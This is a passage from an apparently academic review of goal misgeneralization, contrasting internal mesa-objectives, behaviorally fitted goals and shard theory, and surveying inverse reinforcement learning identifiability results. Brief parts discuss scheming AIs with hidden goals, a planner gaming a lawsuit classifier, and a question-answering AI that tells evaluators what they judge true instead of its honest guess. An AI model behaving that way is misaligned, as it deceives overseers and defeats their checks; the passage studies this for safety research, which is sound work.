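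Koch and Langosco take generalization seriously mainly because a reward function affects a network only through the situations it trains on. Even a reward function that is right about every possible situation therefore doesn't determine how the network will behave outside those it trained on. *refactoring alignment attempt 2*, an online discussion from the same year, considers where the missing information might come from. More data or better inductive biases might favor the right generalization, or techniques aimed at the network's internal objective might provide information that the training data can't. On this account, reading a goal inside the network is one possible source of evidence about how it will generalize.

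In an exchange with Mikulik, Shah separated three possibilities. A network might generalize in some arbitrary harmful way. It might behave in a way that people can sensibly describe, in Dennett's sense, as pursuing a goal other than the training objective. Or it might contain an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. Shah thought readers of the 2019 paper tended to worry about explicit search, and he wanted them to worry about the second possibility and test their proposed solutions against it. A method that works by locating a utility function could pass every test on networks that have one and still be useless on a network that only behaves as if it has one. In the same exchange, Matthew Barnett warned that interpretability tools built to discover a network's objective would struggle if the network had no explicit objective.

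Mikulik thought the role of the intentional stance was "more subtle" than the discussion suggested, because researchers can also study how goals work inside a system. Koch and Langosco thought the objective-focused approach would probably be useful if networks learn to plan flexibly toward goals they represent and researchers can work out how the networks do this. Understanding a goal would then help researchers predict generalization, which is what matters in the end. Supporters of the two approaches can therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about which networks are worth looking inside.

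### Which behavior the goal is fitted to

Koch and Langosco found fitted goals unsatisfactory in two cases. When a goal is fitted only to what the network did in training, many goals fit, and they imply different behavior in new situations. A goal fitted to everything the network would ever do, on the assumption that all of it is optimal, just restates the policy and is as useless for forecasting as a function chosen so that a brick maximizes it.

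Fitting a goal to a complete record of behavior also rules out capability failures, because a network can't do badly at a goal defined by whatever it does. For example, the agent that got stuck near the top of the map when researchers flipped its view would have had the goal of getting stuck there. The fitting procedure could allow for mistakes, so that the inferred goal is closer to what the agent was trying to do. But then somebody has to distinguish mistakes from odd preferences, and Koch and Langosco saw no clear way to do that.

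The same problem came up when Abram Demski, in *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, criticized a definition of "intent alignment" that Hubinger based on the behavioral objective. Demski objected that this made a system's intent a fact about what it brings about, and proposed using the mesa-objective instead. Koch commented that the mesa-objective was too narrow, because he did not expect networks to become explicit maximizers of expected utility and wanted to include messier internal goals that might compete with one another. Demski replied that a fitted goal makes a similar assumption. Both kinds of goal summarize a policy by a function that it optimizes, but they differ in whether the system itself works in those terms. So evidence that a network maximizes nothing in particular would count against a simple fitted goal as well as an explicit internal one.

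Edouard Harris then tried to define both kinds of goal by the range of environments in which the agent is observed. At first he took the mesa-objective to be whatever goal fits the agent's actions in every possible environment, and the behavioral objective to be whatever goal fits them in a limited set. Suppose goals X, Y and Z all fit the limited record, and after a shift the agent does badly at X. It may have lost some competence, or it may never have been pursuing X. On Harris's definitions, an observer would need the complete record to tell which.

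He later wrote that he had the definitions exactly backwards. The behavioral objective should be the one that fits every environment, and a mesa-objective should be one that fits some limited range. He changed his mind because an optimizer can act against its own objective. For example, a person may have happiness as a goal and still often act in ways that don't bring it, so a goal that fits everything the person does could not be happiness.

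Harris had relied on a result by Amin and Singh, who showed that an experimenter can recover an agent's reward function, apart from its scale and zero point, by changing the environment at will and watching the agent's policy in each version. The result assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that the finite sets of states and actions stay the same. In his revised comment, Harris pointed out that an agent might instead behave so inconsistently across environments that the only reward function that fits is a constant one, which values every state equally.

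For example, an agent faces two doors, with an apple behind the left one and a pear behind the right, and it goes left. If it is choosing the fruit it values more, then r(apple) ≥ r(pear), where r is the reward for each fruit. The experimenter swaps the fruit and the agent goes left again, so r(pear) ≥ r(apple). Together these give r(apple) = r(pear), which fits any choice of fruit and so predicts none. But if the experimenter allows rewards for actions as well as for fruit, a reward of 1 for going left fits both trials perfectly. Whether a complete record yields a trivial goal or one that repeats the policy depends on which reward functions the experimenter considers.

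Swapping the fruit is close to the test in *Discovering Agents* (2022), which counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. The agent at the doors does not adapt, at least without further learning. The definition also excludes a rock blocking a stream, because the rock would stay where it is whatever effect it had on the water. An observer can therefore check for goal-directedness without examining the network's internals, but only by changing the environment and watching again.

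Harris concluded that nobody should speak of "the" mesa-objective of an agent without saying which range of environments it applies to, because an agent might pursue one goal coherently in one range and a different goal in another. Researchers could check whether an agent has a coherent goal within a range by running every experiment in that range and seeing whether anything other than a constant reward fits. Specifying the range is useful for fitted goals, but both of his definitions infer the goal from behavior, so neither captures what Hubinger and colleagues meant by a mesa-objective. His own reason for the reversal depends on their meaning, because a person can act against the goal of happiness only if something other than the person's actions makes happiness the goal.

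Koch objected to placing the same agent in every possible environment, since in reality no sharp boundary separates an agent from its surroundings. He suggested tying the mesa-objective to a limited set of changed environments and requiring it to depend on the network's internal features. Demski worried that any such set might leave out the change that matters. Harris pointed out that the boundary is clear enough in a simulated game, because the policy and the environment are separate pieces of software. Demski's worry applies there too, since someone still has to choose which changes to test.

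The dispute between Everitt and Mikulik is empirical only if the goal is fitted to a limited record of behavior that leaves out the situations to be predicted. A goal fitted to a complete record predicts perfectly by construction. When the record is limited, an observer with no preference among the goals that fit it often has no definite forecast to test. In practice, observers favor simple goals or start from the training reward, as Everitt did with the DQN. A fair test would therefore fix the record, the candidate goals, and their weights in advance.

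In the two-door example, suppose an observer has seen only the first trial and thinks "wants the apple" and "goes left" are equally likely. The observer then gives each door a 50 percent chance after the swap. A researcher who has correctly identified what drives the choice can predict better, using evidence from the first arrangement alone. Once the observer has seen the agent go left after the swap, the researcher loses that advantage and would have to show a new one on some further change, such as a locked left door.

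## The view that learned heuristics, not goals, explain new behavior

If an agent goes through the left door whichever fruit is behind it, its behavior can be explained without a goal. Some researchers think most trained networks are more like this agent than like a planner, but have learned many tendencies, and the situation determines which ones are active. On this view, it would be a mistake to look for a single goal, either inside the network or in its behavior. To predict what the network will do after a distribution shift, an observer would have to know which tendencies it learned and what activates each of them.

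### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory, at first to explain how people come to have values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and not in others. Turner illustrated the idea with an agent that starts on the left side of a maze and is trained to reach a red exit somewhere in the right half. He expected the network to learn one shard that favors moves to the right and another that favors moves toward red things. In new mazes, the agent might competently go right when it sees nothing red and competently head for red squares when it sees them. A network with a single internal goal would instead search for the exit in any maze.

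Suppose the first part always adds 2 to the network's score for moving right. The second adds 3 to the score for moving toward a red square if the square is close, but only 0.5 if it is far away. When the agent has two moves and one scores d higher than the other, it chooses the higher-scoring move with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). If the red square is on the left, the agent goes left 73 percent of the time when the square is close and 18 percent when it is far. An observer who saw equal numbers of both cases and fitted one fixed preference would predict about 46 percent, which is too low when the square is close and too high when it is far.

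A single goal could produce much the same pattern, though. In the corridor with one reward for the coin and another for the right end, a planner that discounts later rewards can go to a near coin and ignore a far one. But its choice should depend on the number of steps to each reward. If a red square just behind a long wall attracts the agent as strongly as an equally close one it could reach directly, the agent is probably responding to how close the square looks.

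In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Turner proposed measurements of this kind and invited readers to predict the results for a network that had learned to find cheese near the top right corner of mazes. Many of the questions concerned the square where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. Turner asked whether, with other distances held constant, the network is more likely to take the cheese when it is closer in a straight line or when it is fewer steps away, and whether any effect of steps might be an artifact. A network that picks the right move 95 percent of the time makes 5 right moves in a row 77 percent of the time but 20 in a row 36 percent of the time, even if distance has no effect on which way it tends to head.

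If separate parts of the network drive visits to the cheese and visits to the corner, researchers should be able to suppress one part and leave most of the other intact. Turner also asked readers how likely it was that researchers could cut visits to the cheese by 50, 70, 90 or 99 percent without cutting visits to the corner by more than a quarter. Readers then had to divide their confidence among three descriptions of the network: it plans over a single mesa-objective, it has several goals that different contexts activate, or it does something weirder than either.

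Shard theory allows for goals. Its defenders say that an agent made of shards can choose actions by modeling their consequences. They deny only that it searches for actions that optimize one objective that stays fixed across situations. A shard that evaluates outcomes is in effect an internal goal that applies only in some situations.

Turner has also said that the theory does not yet make precise predictions. A forecaster needs to know which shards a new situation will activate, and how strongly. Anyone who decides this only after seeing the behavior can explain whatever the agent does, much as a defender of internal goals can blame any wrong forecast on a faulty world model.

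### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Nora Belrose and Pope took a stronger position in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They reject "goal realism," the view that an AI's goals are more fundamental than its behavior and explain it. They prefer "goal reductionism," the view that talk of goals is just a way of sorting patterns of behavior. On this view, an AI learns many heuristics that are activated in different contexts, and people can choose whether to summarize them as a goal. Everitt also treated a goal as a description, but he expected a single goal to keep predicting behavior well in new situations, which reductionists see no general reason to expect.

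Belrose and Pope responded to the argument that training will probably produce AIs with hidden goals, because so many different goals would lead to good behavior in training. They said the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those problems give wrong answers elsewhere, yet the network generalizes to new sums. Training could also have found a bad solution. When Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out data, the networks were nearly perfect in training but no better than chance on new data. The networks' parameters were usually close to those that ordinary training finds.

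So even when many goals fit a network's behavior, they need not be equally likely. This helps anyone who forecasts from behavior, but the evidence comes from new sums that are much like the sums in training. In CoinRun, "go right" was also a real pattern in the training levels, and it carried over very well to new levels.

Belrose and Pope would predict an AI's goals from the behavior in its training data, because they argue that training makes networks imitate that behavior. They consider even reinforcement learning a kind of imitation, in which the network also learns to avoid attempts that earned less reward than expected. If the data show someone pursuing a goal, they expect the network to behave as if it were pursuing a similar one. They acknowledge that the data may contain conflicting patterns. Forecasting behavior in new situations depends mostly on knowing which patterns will have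 more influence in each situation, which they acknowledge is an open question.

Belrose and Pope also reject the assumption that an agent must have a perfectly definite goal. A frog snaps at flies, which are also small black dots. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection could not favor aiming at flies over aiming at small black dots, since both catch the same flies, and he took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope answer that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. But a forecaster may have to predict what the frog will do when someone flicks a black pellet past it, and that question has an answer even if there is no fact about which of the two the frog is after.

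The strongest example for this view is a system that does have an internal objective. In a hypothetical hospital planner, a language model proposes N plans, a classifier estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its behavior depends on what the language model tends to propose as well as on the classifier. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, and the classifier gives this plan the lowest estimate. With the same objective throughout, the system picks this plan about 0.1 percent of the time when it considers 10 proposals per decision, 63 percent with 10,000, and more than 99 percent with 50,000.

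This is a good reason not to forecast from the objective alone, but a weaker reason against studying the system's internals, because a researcher who had studied the language model and the classifier, and knew N, could predict all three results. When N is large, a researcher can also predict well from the objective alone, as long as they describe it as "a low estimate from this classifier" rather than "no lawsuits."

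Belrose and Pope doubt that training would usually produce a separate objective. They quote Beren Millidge, who points out that a system able to pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current goal, so specializing is more efficient. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model suggests instead that training would favor a separate objective in networks that have to handle many kinds of situation.

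### Reaching the same outcome by many routes

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that a system cannot keep reaching an outcome past unexpected obstacles without something that works like a goal. He says that an AI "wants" an outcome, in a behaviorist sense, if it reaches that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. For example, people might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. A system that switched targets at every obstacle would rarely finish a long task, so Soares expected systems that are better at long tasks to show more of this wanting.

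Soares makes no claim about internal states, so his argument supports fitted goals more directly than internal ones. It also leaves open which goal the system has. He thought an AI would probably want some mix of things that correlated with its developers' intended goal during training, rather than exactly that goal.

A simple rule can also reach an outcome by many routes. In a maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall, a network that always keeps a wall on its right will eventually pass through every corridor, so it always finds the cheese without evaluating anything. If researchers add a detached block of wall and put the cheese beside it, the same rule can take the network back to its starting point without reaching the cheese. Testing more mazes of the first kind would not have revealed this failure, so testing for a goal requires varying the kind of obstacle.

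### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), describes a range of cases between a planner and a set of habits. In a cleanly goal-directed system, one part, the "goal slot," holds the goal, and another, the "goal-pursuing engine," holds the world model and the skills. If training changes the goal, the same engine pursues the new one. In a messy system, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say where goals end and beliefs or skills begin. Belrose and Pope quote his description of the goal slot to illustrate realism, but Carlsmith doubts that people have one.

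He compares two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants the job so that he can donate his pay to help them, while Fred loves the work. Bob would probably do the job worse than Fred, because his compassion would distract him and make him handle the animals less roughly. If a network's values and skills are mixed together like Bob's, an intervention on its goal may also change its competence, which makes the result harder to interpret.

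Carlsmith also calls a system "sphex-ish," after a wasp known for its rigid routines, if it appears to pursue a goal but stops when its inputs change a little. The trait is a matter of degree, and he suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task from a description, but they also grab a cookie because they walked past the jar. AlphaStar, a network trained to play the game StarCraft, adapts to some kinds of variety but is brittle in other ways. Carlsmith expects varied environments to favor planning, but the need for speed in a narrow range of situations to favor heuristics. A trader with good rules of thumb for bonds may beat one who reasons through every trade, but the same rules would work badly in another market.

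Someone could also take the safer position of not choosing a side. Carlsmith imagines a person who says only that a network is a policy that reliably earns high reward in training, and who won't predict whether its behavior in other situations will point in any consistent direction.

Ngo and colleagues' definition of internal goals covers many cases between simple heuristics and explicit goal pursuit, because it requires neither a search nor a single goal. An agent whose shards plan toward different outcomes could meet this definition. Ngo and colleagues also suggest that a network might learn a goal together with narrow exceptions for the few training cases in which the goal didn't match the reward. They mention a stricter reading of their definition, which would require the network to pursue an outcome even when it isn't useful for anything else.

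Much of the dispute is therefore about how wide a range of situations one evaluation controls. Hubinger and colleagues had in mind a goal that controls a network's choices in a very wide range of situations, while a shard might control them only near red squares. But a rule that never compares outcomes, such as keeping a wall on the right, is a different kind of mechanism, because changing what the outcomes are worth doesn't affect the rule until the network is trained further.

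Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree also assumes that researchers can measure it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that they cannot measure it objectively, and questions an attempt to do so with classifiers that distinguish networks trained on sparse loss functions from those trained on dense ones. Forecasts of behavior partly avoid this difficulty because researchers can score them without agreeing on what a goal is.

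### Four tests

Suppose a network trains in mazes where a red coin is always at the right end. The coin charges the network's battery, and the network can see a battery gauge, which always starts low. The table shows what each view implies about four changes, if the goal is fitted only to training runs.

| Change | Internal goal | Fitted goal | Learned heuristics | Same prediction if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
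| Coin in a new place | Goes to the coin or the right end, whichever is the goal | Split, since both goals fit | Goes to the coin if it is near, otherwise right | Training also moved the coin |
| Usual route blocked | Gets around | Gets around | Gets around familiar obstacles, sticks at others | The obstacle is a familiar kind |
| Red cube on one side, blue coin on the other | Follows the goal's weights for color and shape | Split, since either feature fits | Choice varies with context | Training included such choices |
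| Battery already full | Ignores the coin if the goal is a charged battery | Split, since coin and charge both fit | Goes to the coin as usual | Training included full batteries |

Like the corridor, the blocked route cannot distinguish between the first two views, but if an agent got around an unfamiliar kind of obstacle, that would be evidence against simple heuristics. Brown and Young's agents faced choices like the one between the cube and the coin. To test for shards with such a choice, researchers would have to vary something that should not matter to a planner, such as wall color, and see whether the preference changes.

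The battery test is the easiest to misread. A network that has only seen low gauges may never have learned that a coin adds nothing to a full battery, so it could go to the coin even if its goal is a charged battery. Researchers would first have to check that the network predicts the coin will add no charge. If it does and still goes to the coin, its goal may be the coin itself, or it may be following a habit. Placing an unfamiliar obstacle between the network and the coin would help distinguish these two possibilities.

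## How far behavior in training can settle behavior elsewhere

In three of the four tests, an observer who has seen only training runs has to split the forecast, because more than one goal fits those runs. Watching more runs of the same kind would not change this. Researchers who study inverse reinforcement learning have worked out how much of the uncertainty unlimited data could remove, and what it would take to remove the rest. Some of their results limit forecasts based on behavior, while others limit forecasts based on a goal, however the goal was found.

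### Two kinds of ambiguity

An observer may be unable to tell two rewards apart because they lead to the same behavior in every situation, or because nobody has yet tried a situation where the behavior would differ. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call these representational and experimental unidentifiability. In their setting, an agent moves among a fixed set of states, receives a reward R(s) for arriving in state s, and always acts optimally. The observer knows how the environment works and sees the agent's whole policy.

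Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what the agent does. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This representational ambiguity doesn't affect forecasts, because such rewards lead to the same behavior in every environment.

Experimental ambiguity can make a forecast wrong. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent on a grid takes the shortest path to square x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is too, though less so, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. The observer can find out by moving the walls. In one rearranged grid, the agent prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the agent discounts by 0.8 per step and stays where it arrives, going 4 steps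 to y is better than going 11 steps to x only if y's reward is more than 0.8⁷ (about 21 percent) of x's.

An experimenter who could rebuild the environment at will, as in the result that Harris used, would need few trials. Amin and Singh's method pairs off the states and lets the agent choose, in each pair, whether to stay or move to the other state. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. Then, in each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjusting α after each trial halves the uncertainty about every state's reward at once. The number of trials grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. With 1,000 states, about 27 trials would be enough to estimate every reward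 to within 1 percent of the range: 10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 for the gambles.

Behavior in one environment reveals much less. Amin and Singh ran simulations on 10-by-10 grids in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best single-grid method they tried had an error of more than 5 for at least one square.

Although these trials show the observer some off-distribution behavior, a few dozen would be enough for the observer to predict what the agent does in every other environment with the same states. But an agent made of shards would not pursue one fixed reward in all of these environments, and an agent whose world model fails in some of them would not pursue its reward optimally there.

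### When the new environment works differently

Often nobody can run such trials in advance. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider an observer who fits a reward in one environment and uses it in another. The reward, R(s, a, s′), can depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. T₁(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′ in training, and T₂(s′ | s, a) is the corresponding probability in the new environment. An agent that maximizes expected reward responds only to each action's average reward over the possible next states, so the observer can't tell from its behavior in training how that average divides among those states.

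Take any reward R₁ and any function L that assigns a number to each state and action. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always a reward R₂ such that, summing over s′,

Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) for every s and a, and

Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = L(s, a) for every s and a where T₁ and T₂ differ.

R₂ fits the training behavior exactly as well as R₁ does, but wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, R₂ can give it any average reward. For each state and action, the two lines are linear equations in the unknown rewards for the next states. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution and such an R₂ exists.

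Suppose an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and a reward R₁ gives 1 in either room. A reward R₂ that gives −29 in the red room and 31 in the blue room also averages 1. If the probability of the red room rises to 60 percent, R₁ still averages 1 but R₂ averages −5. If it rises only to 51 percent, R₂ would need values of −299 and 301 to average −5. After a small change, then, the two averages can differ this much only if one of the rewards is extreme. An observer with good reason to think extreme rewards unlikely can therefore predict behavior after such a change better than the theorem suggests.

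Larger changes don't need extreme rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. It slips in the same way in the other directions. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any of the three rightward moves and −1 for any of the three leftward ones, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. Both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for left, and 0 for up or down, so they produce the same behavior on the slippery grid. If the grid stops being slippery, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

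Skalse and Abate also prove that any change in the dynamics causes this problem, even if it affects only one state. Whatever the true reward is, some other reward fits the training behavior equally well but differs too much from the true one to guarantee a good forecast in the new environment.

The ambiguity can be harmless in the original environment. Suppose an agent sometimes makes mistakes but takes better actions more often, according to a known rule. Skalse and Abate show that any reward that fits its complete policy then ranks all possible policies correctly in that environment. The observer therefore has enough data for the original environment, but not for predicting behavior in a new one.

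Moving the coin in CoinRun causes a slightly different problem. The game's rules stay the same, but the agent enters situations it never reached in training, so its training behavior provides little evidence about the rewards there. Skalse and colleagues note that when two environments have very different reachable states, the inferred reward depends mostly on the inductive bias of the inference method.

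### What assumptions and variety can buy

The transfer theorem applies only when rewards can depend on the next state. If a reward depends only on the current state and action, there is no reward to shift among next states. Restricting rewards in this way could help the observer, since many plausible goals, such as being at the coin, concern states alone. Skalse and Abate point out that the restriction has to hold both for the agent's actual reward and for the rewards that the observer's method can return. Restricting only the actual reward does not help, because every reward has misleading alternatives. Even when both conditions hold, some ambiguity can remain. In the corridor, the goals of being at the coin and being at the right end both concerned states alone, but the training runs did not determine their relative weight.

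The observer also has to know how much the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose the agent can go straight to a finish or make a stop on the way, and we add 90 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtract 100 from the reward for the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the changes cancel, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, but with a factor of 0.8 they make the detour worth 10 more. Skalse and Abate prove that if the forecast uses a discount factor even slightly different from the one behind the training behavior, the inferred reward can be as misleading as it can be when the dynamics change. This holds whenever actions matter at all.

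Another option is to favor simple rewards. If the true reward is probably simple and the observer also looks for a simple one, then any guarantee that holds among simple rewards holds with high probability. But this helps only if such a guarantee exists. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" are both simple, so favoring simple rewards may not distinguish them.

Varied training environments can reduce the ambiguity without these assumptions. In the example with two rooms, an observer who knew the action's average reward at even odds would know only that the two rewards add up to 2. If the observer also knew the average when one room had a 60 percent chance, they could work out both rewards, and so the average at any other odds. For an action with m possible results, the observer would need the averages from m sufficiently different environments. Real behavior usually reveals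 less than exact averages, so in practice an observer would need more environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) takes this approach, using several tasks to infer a reward that also applies to new tasks. Varied environments can't determine the reward for a result that never occurs in any of them.

### A known goal and an unknown world model

So far, the observer has known how the environment works and assumed that the agent does too. Bellot and colleagues study an observer who knows the agent's goal but not what the agent expects to happen.

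They assume that the agent behaves as if it had a causal model of its surroundings and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model, but they make no claim about whether the network contains such a model. The observer can see the utility, Y, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent is also "grounded" in training, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of every decision there. The observer has unlimited data on those effects, so the agent must have tried every decision.

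Someone then fixes a variable Z in the environment at the value z, and the agent takes this into account. Many world models may fit the training data but disagree about what happens next. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision under all of these models, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains.

If the agent observes nothing else before deciding, the condition for ruling out a decision d* is that some other decision d satisfies

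P_d(z) E_d[Y | z] − (P_d*(z) E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z)) > 0.

P_d(z) is the share of training cases in which Z equals z when the agent chooses d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. If the agent also observes a context c, the averages condition on c as well, and P(c, z) replaces P(z) in the two products. Each side of the subtraction is then divided by P(c, z) + 1 − P(z), calculated for that side's decision.

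The condition compares d at its worst with d* at its best. If Z already equaled z in a training case, setting it to z changes nothing, so the result is already in the data. In all other cases, the agent could expect any result, so the condition treats d as worthless and d* as perfect. If d still does better overall, no agent that fits the assumptions would choose d*.

For example, suppose Z equals z in 90 percent of training cases, and in those cases the average utility is 0.9 for d and 0.2 for d*. The left side is then 0.81 − (0.18 + 0.10) = 0.53, so the observer can rule out d*. But if the decision has no effect on Z, the left side can't exceed 2P(z) − 1, so without further assumptions the observer can rule out a decision only if Z already had its new value in more than half of the training cases.

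Bellot and colleagues illustrate the problem with a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure is coded as 0 or 1, and an outcome of 1 is good. There are five equally common types of patient, which the AI can't tell apart. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the outcome of treatment 0, then treatment 1.

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training | Model A, pressure fixed at 1 | Model B, pressure fixed at 1 |
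|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both world models fit all the training data, and an AI with either one chooses treatment 1 in training. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The models still make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, but not for the other types. An AI with model A expects a utility of 1/5 from treatment 0 and 4/5 from treatment 1, so it keeps choosing treatment 1. An AI with model B expects 4/5 from treatment 0 and 2/5 from treatment 1, so it switches to treatment 0.

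Neither treatment meets the condition for ruling it out. The left side is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8 for treatment 1. Without the training data, the observer would know only that the advantage the AI expects from treatment 1 is between −1 and 1. The data narrow this to between −0.4 and 0.8, but that range still allows either decision. Since only 40 percent of patients had a blood pressure of 1 in training, no set of training outcomes could have been enough to rule out either treatment.

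An AI with either world model has the same goal, the good outcome. Finding that goal inside the network therefore gives no better forecast than fitting it to behavior, as with Everitt's planner. In the medical example, the observer also cannot tell which model the AI has, because both make correct predictions about everything in training. A forecaster would need to know what the AI expects to happen to patients of types 2, 3 and 5. This is a reason to look inside the network, more for the world model than for the goal.

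The theorem allows for every world model that fits the data, including strange ones, so further assumptions can narrow the range. If nothing hidden affected both blood pressure and the outcome, patients whose blood pressure was already 1 would be a fair guide to everyone else. Treatment 1 always worked for them and treatment 0 worked half the time, so the observer would predict that the AI chooses treatment 1. That prediction may fail if the AI doesn't make the same assumption. Bellot and colleagues also show that the limits tighten if the AI is grounded in several environments.

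Other changes make the AI less predictable. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will change, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the training data. In one calculation, slight errors in the AI's predictions during training lower the worst cases from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88.

Uncertainty about the goal also weakens the forecast. Suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured outcome in at least 90 percent of the cases where that outcome is good. The limits are then −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's notion relates to the measured outcome, both limits fall to −1, and training behavior does not help the forecast.

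### Recovering a world model from behavior

An observer who lacks the agent's world model might try to recover it from behavior. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible for an agent that is competent at enough different goals. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and the paper's method derives a world model from a policy and its goals.

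Their agent receives a goal as an input. A goal might be to reach one state and then another, or to complete either of two such sequences. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, someone who can only query the policy can estimate P with an error of at most

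√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The agent doesn't have to be very good. Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds only half as often as it could. The error is at most 0.1 if the agent does this well on all goals of up to 101 steps, and at most 0.01 if it does so on all goals of up to 10,001 steps.

The method offers the agent two incompatible goals and checks which one it pursues. For example, someone could ask the agent to make an action succeed either at most r times in n attempts or more than r times. The value of r at which the agent changes its choice gives a rough estimate of how often the action succeeds.

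The medical AI pursued only one goal, so its behavior revealed much less. The theorem does not cover networks trained on CoinRun, which also learn from a single reward. It does not cover agents that are good only at goals they can achieve with their next action, either. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind provides no information about the transition probabilities.

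The recovered model describes the environment in which the agent is competent. It may be inaccurate about rare events, and it need not describe what happens if the environment's rules change. For example, an agent could be very good at reaching goals with patients as they are, yet its behavior could reveal nothing about what it expects from a drug that nobody has used.

The theorem also does not show that the agent plans with its world model, because it applies to any policy that is competent enough, whatever computation produces it. A table that listed the right action for every goal and history would qualify. Someone could extract the environment's probabilities from the table, even though nothing in it predicts the result of an action. Researchers would still need interventions to show that a network plans.

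### When the goal and the world model are both uncertain

As with the delivery robot, different combinations of goals and world models can produce the same choices. An agent that maximizes expected utility multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value, so a higher value can make up for a lower probability.

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 6 or press a button that sometimes opens a chest. Agent A thinks the chest opens half the time and values its contents at 10. Agent B thinks it opens a quarter of the time and values its contents at 20. Both value pressing the button at 5, so both take the sure reward. If both then learn that the chest opens 40 percent of the time, pressing the button is worth 4 to agent A and 8 to agent B, and only agent B presses it. Agent B's goal has not changed, but an observer who assumed that it shared agent A's goal and beliefs would have wrongly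 predicted that it would take the sure reward.

This goal–environment ambiguity is smaller for actions whose results the agent has often seen, because a competent agent's expectations about them should be close to the truth. It is largest for actions that the agent avoids. Varying the odds and the contents of the chest separately would help to tell the agents apart, and so would reading what each one expects to happen when it presses the button.

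Even an agent that adapts well to every change can have the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls an agent "robustly capable" if, after any shift, its policy is still optimal for the training objective. In one of the paper's examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. If the station's wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, a robustly capable agent stops relying on the gauge and infers the wind from the other measurements.

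The reports do not record sunshine, so the developers cannot check the AI's answers about it directly. Like the agent that judges code, the AI might learn to give whatever answer its evaluators would judge to be true, instead of its own best guess. The paper proves that even if all the feedback is correct, no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior is certain to produce the honest agent. Such a strategy might still make honesty likely, and the proof leaves open whether evidence from inside the network could tell the two kinds of agent apart.

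## What the goal misgeneralization experiments show

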